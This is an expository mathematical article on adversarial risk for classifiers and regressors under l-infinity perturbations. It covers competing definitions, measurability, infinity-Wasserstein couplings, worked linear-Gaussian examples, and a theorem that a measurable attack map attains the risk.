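# Adversarial risk under l-infinity perturbations: its definition, when it is well defined, and its representation as ordinary risk under a shifted distribution

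## What adversarial risk is, and what has to be proved about it

Adversarial risk is the average, over the data, of the worst loss an adversary can cause by slightly altering each input before the predictor processes it. Researchers use it mainly to study classifiers, such as image-recognition networks, that label ordinary inputs correctly but mislabel slightly altered versions of them, called adversarial examples. The average may not exist, and it takes a proof to show that the risk equals an ordinary average loss under a changed data distribution.

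### Definition

Let X be a random input, a vector of d real numbers, let Y be its label, and let P be their joint distribution. A predictor f turns an input x into a prediction f(x), and a loss ℓ(f(x), y), which is never negative, measures how far the prediction falls from the label y. In classification the simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The natural risk of f is its expected loss on unperturbed data:

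R(f; P) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ].

Now give an adversary a budget ε. The adversary may replace x by any point of the l-infinity ball

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i },

which is a closed cube with centre x and side 2ε. If x is an image, every pixel value may change by up to ε, all of them at once, so a corner of the cube lies at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from the centre. For this ball Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, define the adversarial risk as

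R(f; P, ε) = E[ sup { ℓ(f(x′), Y) : x′ in B(X, ε) } ].

The supremum, written sup, is the least upper bound of the losses in the ball, and it is the largest loss whenever some point in the ball attains it. Since the ball around x contains x, the adversarial risk is never smaller than the natural risk, and the two are equal at ε = 0.

The supremum is inside the expectation, so the adversary sees each input and its label before choosing a perturbation. Suppose a classifier assigns label 1 to nonnegative numbers and label 0 to negative numbers. The data consist of two equally likely points, 0.05 with label 1 and −0.05 with label 0, and ε is 0.1. The adversary can push either point across zero, so the adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss is 1. If the adversary had to add the same perturbation to every input, it could cause an error on only one of the two points, and the risk would be 1/2.

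The perturbation changes the input but not the label, so the loss at x′ compares the prediction at x′ with the label of the original x, even if the correct label at x′ is different.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) did much to popularise this quantity in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, where they cast adversarial training (fitting a network to perturbed examples) as minimising it. They trace this kind of robust optimisation back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The terminology is still not settled. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) call the worst-case-in-a-ball objective "robust optimization" and use "adversarial risk" for a different quantity, in which the adversary may move an input any distance but incurs a penalty proportional to the square of that distance.

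### Rival definitions

Other definitions differ in when they count a perturbation as successful. Let c(x) be the true label of any possible input x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare with f(x′), the prediction at the perturbed point. The "prediction change" risk compares it with the original prediction f(x). The "corrupted instance" risk compares it with the original input's true label c(x), and is the adversarial risk defined above with the 0-1 loss. The "error region" risk compares it with the perturbed input's true label c(x′). Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball" and the error-region risk "exact in the ball".

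If the true label never changes within the budget, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks are equal. If the classifier is also right on all unperturbed inputs, the prediction-change risk equals them too. Imperceptible changes to photographs plausibly meet the condition on the true label. Outside such settings the definitions can give very different results, as Diochnos and colleagues show with rules on strings of bits. Suppose a classifier answers 1 exactly when twenty particular bits are all 1, while the true rule needs only two of those twenty. By Diochnos and colleagues' formulas, an adversary facing uniformly random strings must flip about ten bits on average to change the prediction, but never more than three to reach a string that the classifier gets wrong. The prediction-change measure therefore makes a bad classifier look robust, and it assigns zero risk to a classifier that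 gives every input the same label, however often that label is wrong.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) object to keeping the label fixed when the input is perturbed. They argue that if a small change turns one object into another, a classifier that changes its label accordingly is correct, and that penalising it creates an apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness. They instead compare the tested classifier with a base classifier, such as human vision. A perturbation from x to x′ counts against the tested classifier only if the base classifier gives both inputs the same label and the tested classifier agrees with it at x but not at x′.

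A small example shows how all four differ. Let X be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, let the true label be 1 when X ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and let ε be 0.1. One classifier switches from label 0 to label 1 at 0.3 instead of 0, and has a natural risk of 0.15. Another switches at 0, so it labels every point correctly.

| Definition | Input x counts if some x′ in its ball has | Risk, switch at 0.3 | Risk, switch at 0 |
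|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Base classifier c | c(x′) = c(x) = f(x), but f(x′) ≠ c(x) | 0.05 | 0 |

For the misplaced switch, the corrupted-instance risk comes from the inputs between 0 and 0.4. Those below 0.3 are already misclassified, and the adversary can move the others below 0.3. The error-region risk also includes the inputs between −0.1 and 0, because the adversary can move them into the region where the classifier errs.

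As the last column shows, a perfect classifier can have positive risk under the corrupted-instance definition, which is the feature that most often surprises people. The adversary can move any input within 0.1 of the true boundary across it, but the input keeps its original label. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity functions, whose output depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is even or odd. Flipping any one of those bits reverses the output, so the true function has a risk of 1 when judged against itself. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains that when the adversary can reach the whole space, a constant function minimises the constant-in-the-ball risk, while the true function minimises the exact-in-the-ball risk.

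Pydi and Jog (2022) state in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that, with two classes, adversarial risk can be zero only if the supports of the classes, roughly the regions where their inputs occur, are at least 2ε apart. Otherwise some point is within ε of both supports, and whichever label the classifier gives that point, the adversary can move inputs from the other class to it and have them misclassified.

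The main reason to keep the fixed label is practical. The error-region risk requires the true label at every point of every ball, and nobody has labels for points outside the data. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, choose the corrupted-instance form of risk for this reason. That form also makes sense when the same input can occur with different labels. No true labelling function exists in that case, so the error-region form has no true label to compare a prediction with. The objection of Suggala and colleagues still limits how adversarial risk can be interpreted, because a positive value may reflect a fragile classifier or classes that really do lie closer together than the budget.

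### Measurability

An expectation is an integral, which is defined only for measurable functions. For a nonnegative quantity g(X), the expectation is the area under the curve that plots the probability that g(X) exceeds t against each t from 0 upwards. The height of the curve at t is the probability of the set of inputs where g is larger than t. If that probability is undefined for some t, the curve has no height there and the area is undefined.

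Some subsets of the line have no length, because ordinary length cannot be extended to all subsets without giving up the rules it obeys. Probability theory therefore begins with the Borel sets, those obtained from open sets by countably many unions, intersections and complements. A function g is Borel measurable if, for every t, the set where g exceeds t is a Borel set. Practically any predictor and loss that one can write down are Borel measurable, so their natural risk exists, though it may be infinite.

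Because it is a supremum, the worst-case loss may not be Borel measurable, even if the loss itself is. Let A be the set of points with a loss above t. The worst-case loss at x exceeds t exactly when B(x, ε) contains a point of A. The inputs x for which this holds form the expansion of A, written A⊕ε, which is the set of inputs from which the adversary can reach A. This set is a union of cubes, one around each point of A. A usually has uncountably many points, and an uncountable union of Borel sets need not be Borel.

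The supremum of uncountably many integrable functions may have no integral. For example, let V be a set of real numbers that is not measurable, meaning that it cannot be assigned a length. For each point v in V, let g_v be the function that is 1 at v and 0 everywhere else. Each g_v has integral zero, but their supremum is 1 on V and 0 elsewhere, so it has no integral. The supremum in the adversarial risk is better behaved because it runs over a cube rather than an arbitrary family, but this has to be proved.

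With two labels and the 0-1 loss, the problem becomes one about sets alone. A classifier that gives label 1 on a decision region A, and label 0 on the complement Aᶜ, has the adversarial risk

R(A; P, ε) = P(Y = 0 and X in A⊕ε) + P(Y = 1 and X in Aᶜ⊕ε).

The risk is defined if both expansions have probabilities. Pydi and Jog prove that the expansion of a Borel region need not be a Borel set, although it always belongs to the wider class of universally measurable sets. They add that ignoring such questions does little harm in applied work but has led to incorrect proofs and insufficient assumptions in some of the theory.

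### Couplings and the infinity-Wasserstein distance

An adversary who moves every input also shifts the distribution of inputs. Measuring that shift requires a distance between distributions that reflects the limit on how far each input can move.

Let μ and ν be two distributions of inputs. A coupling of μ and ν is a joint distribution of two random points Z and Z′ in which Z has distribution μ and Z′ has distribution ν. One can read it as a plan for moving the first distribution onto the second, since it specifies how much of the mass at each place goes where. Different plans involve different distances. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines the Wasserstein distance of finite order p, for p ≥ 1, as

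Wₚ(μ, ν) = the infimum, over all couplings, of ( E[ ‖Z − Z′‖ᵖ ] )^(1/p),

where the infimum is the greatest lower bound and, for the adversary considered here, ‖Z − Z′‖ is the largest difference in any one coordinate. For p = 1 this is the smallest possible average distance. The infinity-Wasserstein distance W∞ replaces the average by the longest move:

W∞(μ, ν) = the infimum, over all couplings, of the essential supremum of ‖Z − Z′‖.

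The essential supremum is the smallest number that the distance exceeds with probability zero. It ignores moves that together carry no mass.

Put half of the mass at 0 and half at 1, and suppose the target distribution has half at 0.1 and half at 0.8. Every coupling sends some amount m, between 0 and 1/2, from 0 to 0.1. The rest of the mass at 0 must go to 0.8, so an amount 1/2 − m travels 0.8. The same amount must go from 1 to 0.1, a distance of 0.9, which leaves m to go from 1 to 0.8. The average distance is

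0.1m + 0.8(1/2 − m) + 0.9(1/2 − m) + 0.2m = 0.85 − 1.4m.

It is smallest at m = 1/2, where it equals 0.15, so W₁ = 0.15. The longest move is 0.9 for every m below 1/2 and falls to 0.2 at m = 1/2, so W∞ = 0.2. In general, Wₚ never decreases as p grows, and its limit is W∞. In this example, W₂ is about 0.158 and W₁₀ is about 0.187.

Pydi and Jog also describe W∞ without couplings, as the infimum of the numbers r for which μ(A) ≤ ν(Aʳ) holds for every Borel set A. Here Aʳ is the set of all points at a distance of at most r from A, the same kind of expansion that arises from the 0-1 loss. In the example, the set {1} has mass 1/2 under the first distribution, and it must be expanded by 0.2 to include the second distribution's mass at 0.8.

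For adversarial risk, the important fact is that W∞(μ, ν) ≤ ε exactly when some coupling moves mass farther than ε with probability zero. If such a coupling exists, its essential supremum is at most ε, so the infimum is too. The converse holds because some coupling always attains the infimum for W∞, as Frank (2025) notes in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. Without this, an infimum of ε would guarantee only couplings whose longest moves come arbitrarily close to ε, perhaps always from above. A bound on W₁ doesn't give the same guarantee, because it limits only the average distance moved. The distributions in the example are 0.15 apart in W₁, but half of the mass has to move 0.2.

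For labelled data, the adversary may move inputs but cannot change labels. Following Liu and colleagues, let the W∞ ball around P consist of all distributions Q of labelled inputs that have the same label distribution as P and in which, for each label y, the distribution of inputs with that label is within W∞ distance ε of the corresponding distribution under P. If labels are real numbers, measuring W∞ on the pairs (x, y) instead would let the adversary use part of the allowed distance ε to change the label.

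An attack map is one way to produce a distribution in this ball of distributions. It is a measurable function T that sends each labelled input (x, y) to a point T(x, y) in B(x, ε), and the pair (T(X, Y), Y) then has a shifted distribution in the ball. The ball also contains distributions that no attack map can produce. For example, if all inputs are at 0 and ε is 0.1, an adversary who tosses a coin for each input can send half of the mass to −0.1 and half to 0.1, but an attack map must send all inputs with the same label to the same point.

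### The three questions

The expectation exists if the worst-case loss is measurable. Measurability depends on the predictor and the loss or, for a classifier, on the shape of its decision region.

Does the adversarial risk equal the largest natural risk over the W∞ ball? When the expectation exists, half of the answer comes free. Take any Q in the ball and, for each label, a coupling that keeps within ε. With probability one, the moved point x′ lies in the ball B(x, ε) around its starting point x, so the loss at x′ cannot exceed the worst-case loss at x. Taking expectations on both sides gives

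R(f; Q) ≤ R(f; P, ε).

Frank states this inequality for every Borel function. The reverse inequality is harder to prove because the supremum is taken separately at each input, while a single distribution Q must combine all the moves. Constructing Q requires choosing a worst or nearly worst point in each ball so that the choice is a measurable function of the input. Such a choice is called a measurable selection.

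Does one shifted distribution attain the risk? Even if the two quantities are equal, the natural risks in the W∞ ball might only approach the adversarial risk, as happens when the loss climbs towards a value that it never takes. If some distribution P* in the ball does attain it, then

R(f; P, ε) = R(f; P*),

and the adversarial risk of f is literally its natural risk on other data. The distribution P* generally depends on f, because an adversary who faces a different predictor will make different moves.

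## A linear classifier on Gaussian data, where everything can be computed

For a linear classifier on Gaussian data, the adversarial risk, the shifted distribution and its distance from the original all have explicit formulas, so all three questions have short answers. It helps here to write the two labels as −1 and 1. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights, w·x is the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ, and b is a constant. It predicts label 1 if the score is positive and label −1 if it is negative. The margin of a labelled input is

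m = y(w·x + b),

which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Many losses depend on the input only through the margin and never increase as the margin grows. The 0-1 loss is one of them if a score of exactly zero counts as an error. Another is the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), a standard choice for training.

### The worst perturbation

Adding a perturbation δ to x changes the margin by y(w·δ), which is a sum of d separate terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ. In an l-infinity ball the adversary can choose each δᵢ between −ε and ε without regard to the others. The i-th term is smallest when δᵢ has size ε and the opposite sign to y·wᵢ, and it then equals −ε|wᵢ|. The worst perturbation is therefore

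δ = −ε·y·sign(w),

where sign(w) is the vector of the signs of the weights. It lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where the l1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For a loss φ(m) that never increases with the margin, the lowest margin gives the largest loss:

sup { φ(y(w·x′ + b)) : x′ in B(x, ε) } = φ( y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁ ).

The right-hand side is a monotone function of a continuous function, so it is Borel measurable, and the expectation exists for every data distribution.

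The l1 norm appears because it is the dual of the l-infinity norm, which defines the cube. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) defines the dual of a norm at w as the largest value of w·v over all vectors v whose norm is at most 1. A perturbation in a ball of radius ε can therefore change a linear score by at most ε times the dual norm of the weights. The Euclidean (l2) norm is its own dual, and the dual of the l1 norm is the l-infinity norm, the largest absolute coordinate. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) lists the vectors that attain these values. For w = (3, −1), the score rises most in the l-infinity ball along (1, −1), by 4ε. In a Euclidean ball it rises most along w, by ε√10 ≈ 3.16ε. In an l1 ball it rises most along (1, 0), the coordinate with the larger absolute weight, by 3ε.

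Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write the worst-case logistic loss as ln(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖₁)). This resembles l1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the average loss to keep weights small. But the norm here is inside the loss, so it has little effect on the loss for inputs with a large margin and a large effect for inputs near the decision boundary.

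### The risk on Gaussian data

Let the two labels be equally likely, and let the inputs with label y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and independent coordinates of variance σ². Set b = 0. The margin y(w·X) is then Gaussian as well, with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. The attack subtracts the constant ε‖w‖₁ from every margin. Under the 0-1 loss the adversarial risk is the probability that the result is negative (a margin of exactly zero has probability zero):

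R(f; P, ε) = Φ( (ε‖w‖₁ − w·μ) / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most t. Suggala and colleagues derive this formula for independent coordinates. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, give the general version, with unequal classes, a constant b and correlated coordinates. Correlation changes the standard deviation of the margin, but the attack still subtracts exactly ε‖w‖₁.

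With d = 100 coordinates, class means of 0.2 and −0.2 in every coordinate, unit variance and all weights equal to 1, we get w·μ = 20, ‖w‖₂ = 10 and ‖w‖₁ = 100. The natural risk is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. With ε = 0.1, the mean margin falls from 20 to 10 and the risk rises to Φ(−1), or 15.9%. With ε = 0.2, the mean margin falls to zero and half of the predictions are wrong. An adversary restricted to a Euclidean ball of the same radius can lower the margin by only 10ε instead of 100ε.

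| Budget ε | Error, l-infinity ball | Error, Euclidean ball of radius ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.25 | 69.1% | 4.0% |

The columns differ because the corners of the cube are farther than ε from the original input in Euclidean distance. With ε = 0.1 they are at distance 1, and a Euclidean ball of radius 1 would also give 15.9%. In the last row, the l-infinity adversary makes the classifier worse than one that ignores its input, which errs half the time at any budget. Pydi and Jog (2019) point out in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* that the same happens for two Gaussian classes on a line. Once the budget exceeds half the distance between the means, a constant classifier does better than the usual threshold halfway between them.

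A change of 0.1 is small next to the noise in a single coordinate, which has standard deviation 1. The attack works because the small changes all push the score in the same direction, while the noise partly cancels across coordinates. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this observation to argue that a linear model can have adversarial examples simply because its input has enough dimensions. If n weights have average size m, the attack can change the score by εmn, which grows in proportion to n, whereas independent noise in the score grows in proportion to √n.

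But the useful signal also grows in proportion to n. In the example with d coordinates, the natural risk is Φ(−0.2√d) and the adversarial risk is Φ(−(0.2 − ε)√d). If ε = 0.1, increasing d from 100 to 400 lowers the adversarial risk from 15.9% to 2.3%. The natural risk falls to about 0.003%, so the attack multiplies the error rate by about 700 instead of 7. If ε = 0.25, the same increase raises the adversarial risk from 69.1% to 84.1%. Extra coordinates help against an attack only if their class means are larger than the budget.

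### The shifted distribution

The worst perturbation depends on the label but is the same for every input with that label. The attack map

T(x, y) = x − ε·y·sign(w)

therefore translates each class rigidly. It is measurable, so there is no problem of measurable selection. Inputs with label y, which had mean yμ, now have mean y(μ − ε·sign(w)) and the same variance. In the example with ε = 0.1, the class means move from 0.2 to 0.1 and from −0.2 to −0.1 in every coordinate, each towards the other class. The natural risk on the new distribution P* is the probability that a Gaussian margin with mean 10 and standard deviation 10 is negative. That is again Φ(−1), or 15.9%, exactly the adversarial risk on the original data.

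In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) use such a translation to find robust classifiers. Their data have a mean of 1 in one coordinate and 3η in all the others, and the perturbation budget is 2η. They show that, for classifiers with positive weights, the adversarial risk equals the natural risk on data with those means reduced to 1 − 2η and η.

The W∞ distance between each original class and its shifted version is exactly ε, provided that at least one weight is nonzero. For the upper bound, couple each input X with its translated copy T(X, y). This coupling moves every point by exactly ε in the largest-coordinate norm, so the distance is at most ε. For the lower bound, choose a coordinate i with wᵢ ≠ 0. The means of the two distributions differ by ε in that coordinate. For any coupling of Z and Z′ with these distributions,

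ess sup ‖Z − Z′‖ ≥ E‖Z − Z′‖ ≥ |E[Zᵢ − Z′ᵢ]| = ε.

No coupling can keep every move below ε, because the mean would then move by less than ε. The middle of the chain shows that the average move is also at least ε, so W₁, W₂ and every other Wₚ equal ε.

P* therefore lies in the W∞ ball around P, so the adversarial risk is the largest natural risk of any distribution in the ball, and P* attains it.

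### A different classifier needs a different shift

The translation depends on the signs of the classifier's weights. For the same data and budget ε = 0.1, a classifier with weight 1 on the first 50 coordinates and −1 on the last 50 has w·μ = 0, because its two halves cancel, so its natural risk is 50%. Its adversarial risk is Φ(1), or 84.1%, since ‖w‖₁ is still 100. But its risk is still 50% on the distribution that is worst for the all-ones classifier, because the class means there are ±0.1 in every coordinate and the two halves cancel again.

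The worst distribution for the half-flipped classifier has means of ±0.1 in the first 50 coordinates and ±0.3 in the last 50. On those data the all-ones classifier has a mean margin of 50·0.1 + 50·0.3 = 20, and hence an error of 2.3%, the same as with no attack at all. Data that an adversary has perturbed to defeat one classifier can thus greatly understate the adversarial risk of another. (For some pairs of classes, one shift does serve as a worst case in a game against all classifiers at once.)

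Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, mark this dependence by writing the predictor h as a superscript on the adversarial distribution. The dependence matters for adversarial training, which alternates between perturbing the data against the current predictor and updating the predictor on the perturbed data. After each update, the data are still perturbed against the previous predictor. Under smoothness assumptions on the predictors and the loss, Zhang and colleagues bound the final adversarial risk by two terms. The first is the average risk of the updated predictors on data perturbed against their predecessors, and the second grows with the Wasserstein distances between successive adversarial distributions. For the rigid translation above, an update changes the adversarial distribution only if it flips the sign of some weight, and each flip moves the class means by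 2ε in that coordinate.

### When the shift is not unique

A coordinate with weight zero has no effect on the score, so the adversary can perturb it in any way within the budget. Suppose a classifier gives weight 1 to the first 50 coordinates and 0 to the rest. Its natural risk is 7.9% and its adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 is 24.0%. To reach 24.0%, the adversary must shift the means of the first 50 coordinates to ±0.1, but it can leave the other 50 alone, move them towards the other class, or perturb each at random. The classifier's natural risk is 24.0% on every resulting distribution, and all of them are in the W∞ ball.

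For other classifiers they are not interchangeable. The all-ones classifier has an error of 6.7% if the adversary leaves the last 50 coordinates alone, and 15.9% if the adversary moves them towards the other class. Under the usual convention that the sign of zero is zero, the adversary leaves them alone. Feng and Paudice match this convention in training. The l1 norm has a kink where a weight is zero, and they set its slope there to zero, as PyTorch does.

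Under attack, the best weight for a coordinate can be zero. After the worst perturbation, coordinate i contributes wᵢμᵢ − ε|wᵢ| to the mean margin. If |μᵢ| < ε, this contribution is negative for any nonzero weight, so using the coordinate only lowers the margin and adds noise. In another example, Tao and colleagues set the mean to 1 in one coordinate and −η in the others, with a budget of 2η. They find that the best linear classifier under attack gives zero weight to every coordinate with mean −η.

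Adversarial training on a two-point data set from Feng and Paudice converges in direction to a weight vector with a zero entry. The points (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2) both have label 1, and the budget is 1/4. For nonnegative weights and b = 0, the worst-case margins are w₁/4 and (w₁ + w₂)/4. The smaller margin does not depend on w₂, so the best weight vector of length 1 is (1, 0). Without an attack, it would be proportional to (2, 1). Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent on the adversarial logistic loss, with any constant step size, converges in direction to the vector with the largest worst-case margin whenever a linear classifier can separate the perturbed classes. On this data set, the distance to (1, 0) shrinks only like ln ln t / ln t after t steps, which is still about 0.19 at a million steps.

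Under the 0-1 loss, more than one shifted distribution attains the adversarial risk, even if every weight is nonzero. The adversary gains nothing by moving an input that the classifier already gets wrong, or one whose margin is too large to overcome. In the all-ones example with ε = 0.1, it is enough to move the 13.6% of inputs with margins between 0 and 10. The resulting distribution is no longer Gaussian, but the classifier's error on it is still 15.9%. The logistic loss strictly increases as the margin shrinks, so the adversary must reduce every margin as far as possible. If all weights are nonzero and the risk is finite, the translated distribution is therefore the only one in the W∞ ball that attains the risk.

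### Squared loss: points move both ways

In linear regression the label y is a real number, the prediction is w·x, and the usual loss is the square of the residual r = y − w·x. This loss grows when the prediction moves away from the label on either side. A perturbation changes the residual to r − w·δ, and the adversary can choose w·δ anywhere between −ε‖w‖₁ and ε‖w‖₁. The best choice is to push the residual further from zero, so the worst loss is

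( |r| + ε‖w‖₁ )².

Take w = (3, −1), ε = 0.1 and a residual of 0.5. The l1 norm of w is 4, so the residual can grow by 0.4, and the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.9² = 0.81. The perturbation (−0.1, 0.1) does this by lowering the prediction by 0.4. If the residual is −0.5, the worst loss is the same but the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1).

In general the attack map is x − ε·sign(r)·sign(w). It moves points with positive residuals one way and points with negative residuals the other, so every residual ends up at least ε‖w‖₁ in size. If both signs are equally likely, the mean of the inputs does not change, even though every point moves. When a residual is exactly zero, sign(r) must be set to either 1 or −1. Setting the sign of zero to zero was harmless for weights, but here it would leave the point in place, with a loss of 0 instead of 0.4² = 0.16. Either sign works, and with a fixed choice, such as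 treating zero as positive, the map is measurable and the shifted distribution attains the adversarial risk.

Expanding the square and taking expectations gives

R(f; P, ε) = E[r²] + 2ε‖w‖₁·E|r| + ε²‖w‖₁².

Fitting a regression by minimising this risk therefore penalises large weights, and the middle term makes the penalty heavier when the residuals are larger. The Lasso, a standard regression method, instead adds a fixed multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the squared error, so its users have to set that multiple according to the noise in the labels.

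Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, make the advantage precise. They study regression against the worst distribution within a Wasserstein ball around n data points, for every order p from 2 to infinity. At p = ∞ their formula gives every input the same budget and reduces to the adversarial risk above, and at p = 2 it gives a known variant called the square-root Lasso. Suppose that the labels follow a true linear rule with weights w* plus noise e₁, …, eₙ. For p = ∞ and the l-infinity ball, their main error bound requires a budget larger than

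2·maxⱼ |Σᵢ xᵢⱼeᵢ| / Σᵢ |eᵢ|,

where xᵢⱼ is coordinate j of input i. Doubling all the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required budget does not depend on the noise level. The mean squared difference between the fitted and the true predictions at the data points is then at most 6ε‖w*‖₁ times the average size of the noise, plus 2ε²‖w*‖₁².

With Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, a suitable budget shrinks like 1/√n, up to a factor that depends on the number of coordinates, and the error bound shrinks at the same rate. Stefansson and colleagues improve the rate to 1/n if w* has few nonzero weights and the inputs meet a further condition that limits how strongly their coordinates depend on one another. They also show that if there are more weights than data points, a small enough budget gives the weights of smallest norm that fit the data exactly, and a large enough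 budget makes all the weights zero.

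## Continuous predictors and losses: one shifted distribution attains the risk

For a linear predictor, a formula gives the worst perturbation, and with it the attack map and the shifted distribution. A neural network has no such formula, but if the network and the loss are continuous, every perturbation ball contains a point where the loss is largest. An adversary can choose these points as a measurable function of the labelled input. The expectation that defines the adversarial risk then exists. It equals the largest natural risk over the W∞ ball, and some distribution P* in that ball attains it.

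### The theorem

Liu and colleagues assume that inputs lie in the unit cube [0, 1]ᵈ, that labels lie between −1 and 1, and that the ball B(x, ε) around every possible input x also fits inside the unit cube. They further assume that the predictor f and the loss ℓ are continuous. Their Lemma 1 states that there is then a measurable attack map T*, with T*(x, y) always in B(x, ε), such that

sup { ℓ(f(x′), y) : x′ in B(x, ε) } = ℓ( f(T*(x, y)), y ).

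If P* denotes the distribution of the pair (T*(X, Y), Y), then W∞(P*, P) ≤ ε and

R(f; P, ε) = R(f; P*).

Their Theorem 1 adds that the adversarial risk equals the supremum of R(f; Q) over all distributions Q in the W∞ ball around P.

The condition on the balls ensures that f is defined wherever the adversary can move an input. It rules out inputs within ε of a face of the cube, such as an image with a completely black pixel, but rescaling the data to leave a border inside the cube makes the condition hold again. Boundedness keeps the loss bounded and the risk finite. The proof below also works on the whole of Euclidean space, except that both sides of the equation may be infinite.

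### Which predictors and losses qualify

A feedforward network alternates affine maps (multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector) with an activation function applied to each coordinate. Affine maps are continuous, so the network is continuous whenever its activation function is. Liu and colleagues use the ReLU activation, max(t, 0), which is continuous. It has no derivative at zero, but the theorem does not require one. Convolutions, max pooling and the softmax function are also continuous. Decision trees and predictors that first round their inputs are discontinuous because their output jumps.

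The squared, absolute and logistic losses qualify. So do the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m) for a margin m, and the ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for negative margins, 0 for margins above ρ, and linear in between. The 0-1 loss does not qualify, even for a continuous score, because it jumps where the score changes sign.

The trouble with the 0-1 loss is not that a worst point might be missing. The loss takes only two values, so some point in each ball always attains the supremum. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, accordingly state the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. But they treat the worst perturbation as a random variable without showing that one can choose it measurably. Continuity makes such a choice possible. For the 0-1 loss and an arbitrary Borel decision region, the worst-case loss itself may fail to be Borel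 measurable, and then no Borel measurable attack map can attain it. (Some losses that jump do still have a P*, depending on the value they take at the jump.)

### From worst points to a shifted distribution

Let L(x, y) = ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss at the point x with label y. L is continuous because f and ℓ are. The ball B(x, ε) is a closed and bounded set in Euclidean space, so L(·, y) has a maximum on it. Therefore M(x, y), the set of points in the ball where L(·, y) is largest, is never empty.

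The worst-case loss is measurable because countably many perturbations are enough to compute it. The perturbations δ with rational coordinates are dense in the cube B(0, ε), and L is continuous, so the supremum of L(x + δ, y) over these perturbations equals the supremum over the whole cube. The worst-case loss therefore exceeds a number t exactly when L(x + δ, y) exceeds t for at least one rational δ. For each such δ, the labelled inputs (x, y) with L(x + δ, y) > t form a Borel set, and a countable union of Borel sets is Borel. The expectation therefore exists.

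M(x, y) may contain several points, so defining a map requires a rule for choosing one. One rule takes the point with the smallest first coordinate, breaks ties by the smallest second coordinate, and so on. Since M(x, y) is closed and bounded, this rule yields exactly one point.

To check that the rule is measurable, let labelled inputs (xₙ, yₙ) converge to (x, y), and let uₙ be points of M(xₙ, yₙ) that converge to a point u. Then u lies in B(x, ε). For every allowed perturbation δ,

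L(uₙ, yₙ) ≥ L(xₙ + δ, yₙ), and in the limit L(u, y) ≥ L(x + δ, y),

so u belongs to M(x, y). Now let m₁(x, y) be the smallest first coordinate of any point in M(x, y), and suppose that m₁(xₙ, yₙ) ≤ t for every n. Choose worst points uₙ whose first coordinate is at most t. They all lie in the unit cube, so some subsequence converges, and its limit is a worst point for (x, y) with first coordinate at most t. The set where m₁ ≤ t is therefore closed, which makes m₁ Borel measurable.

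For the second coordinate, let hₜ(x, y) be the smallest first coordinate among the worst points whose second coordinate is at most t, or infinity if there are none. The same limit argument shows that hₜ is Borel measurable. The chosen point has second coordinate at most t exactly when hₜ = m₁, and the set where two Borel functions agree is a Borel set. The same comparison, with all the coordinates already chosen, works for each later coordinate, and the resulting map is T*.

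Liu and colleagues instead use Aumann's measurable selection principle, which applies to complete spaces, where every subset of a set of probability zero is measurable. The resulting map may differ from a Borel map on a set of probability zero, which doesn't affect expectations. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove a parallel result for an adversary who may move an input any distance at a quadratic penalty. Because this adversary isn't confined to a closed ball, which would guarantee a maximum, they assume that the loss grows at most in proportion to the distance moved, so the penalty eventually outweighs any gain. The set of best points is then nonempty and closed, and a standard theorem gives a Borel measurable choice from it.

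*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) gives an earlier version of the argument that omits this step. It defines the attack map by sending each input to "the" point of largest loss, then uses the distribution this map produces, which may be undefined. For example, if the predictor is constant, every point of every ball is a worst point. Let the inputs be uniform on an interval, let V be a non-measurable subset of that interval, and send x to x + ε if x is in V and to x − ε otherwise. This map always picks a worst point, but it is not measurable, so the moved input has no well-defined distribution. The risk is still well defined, and measurable maps attain it.

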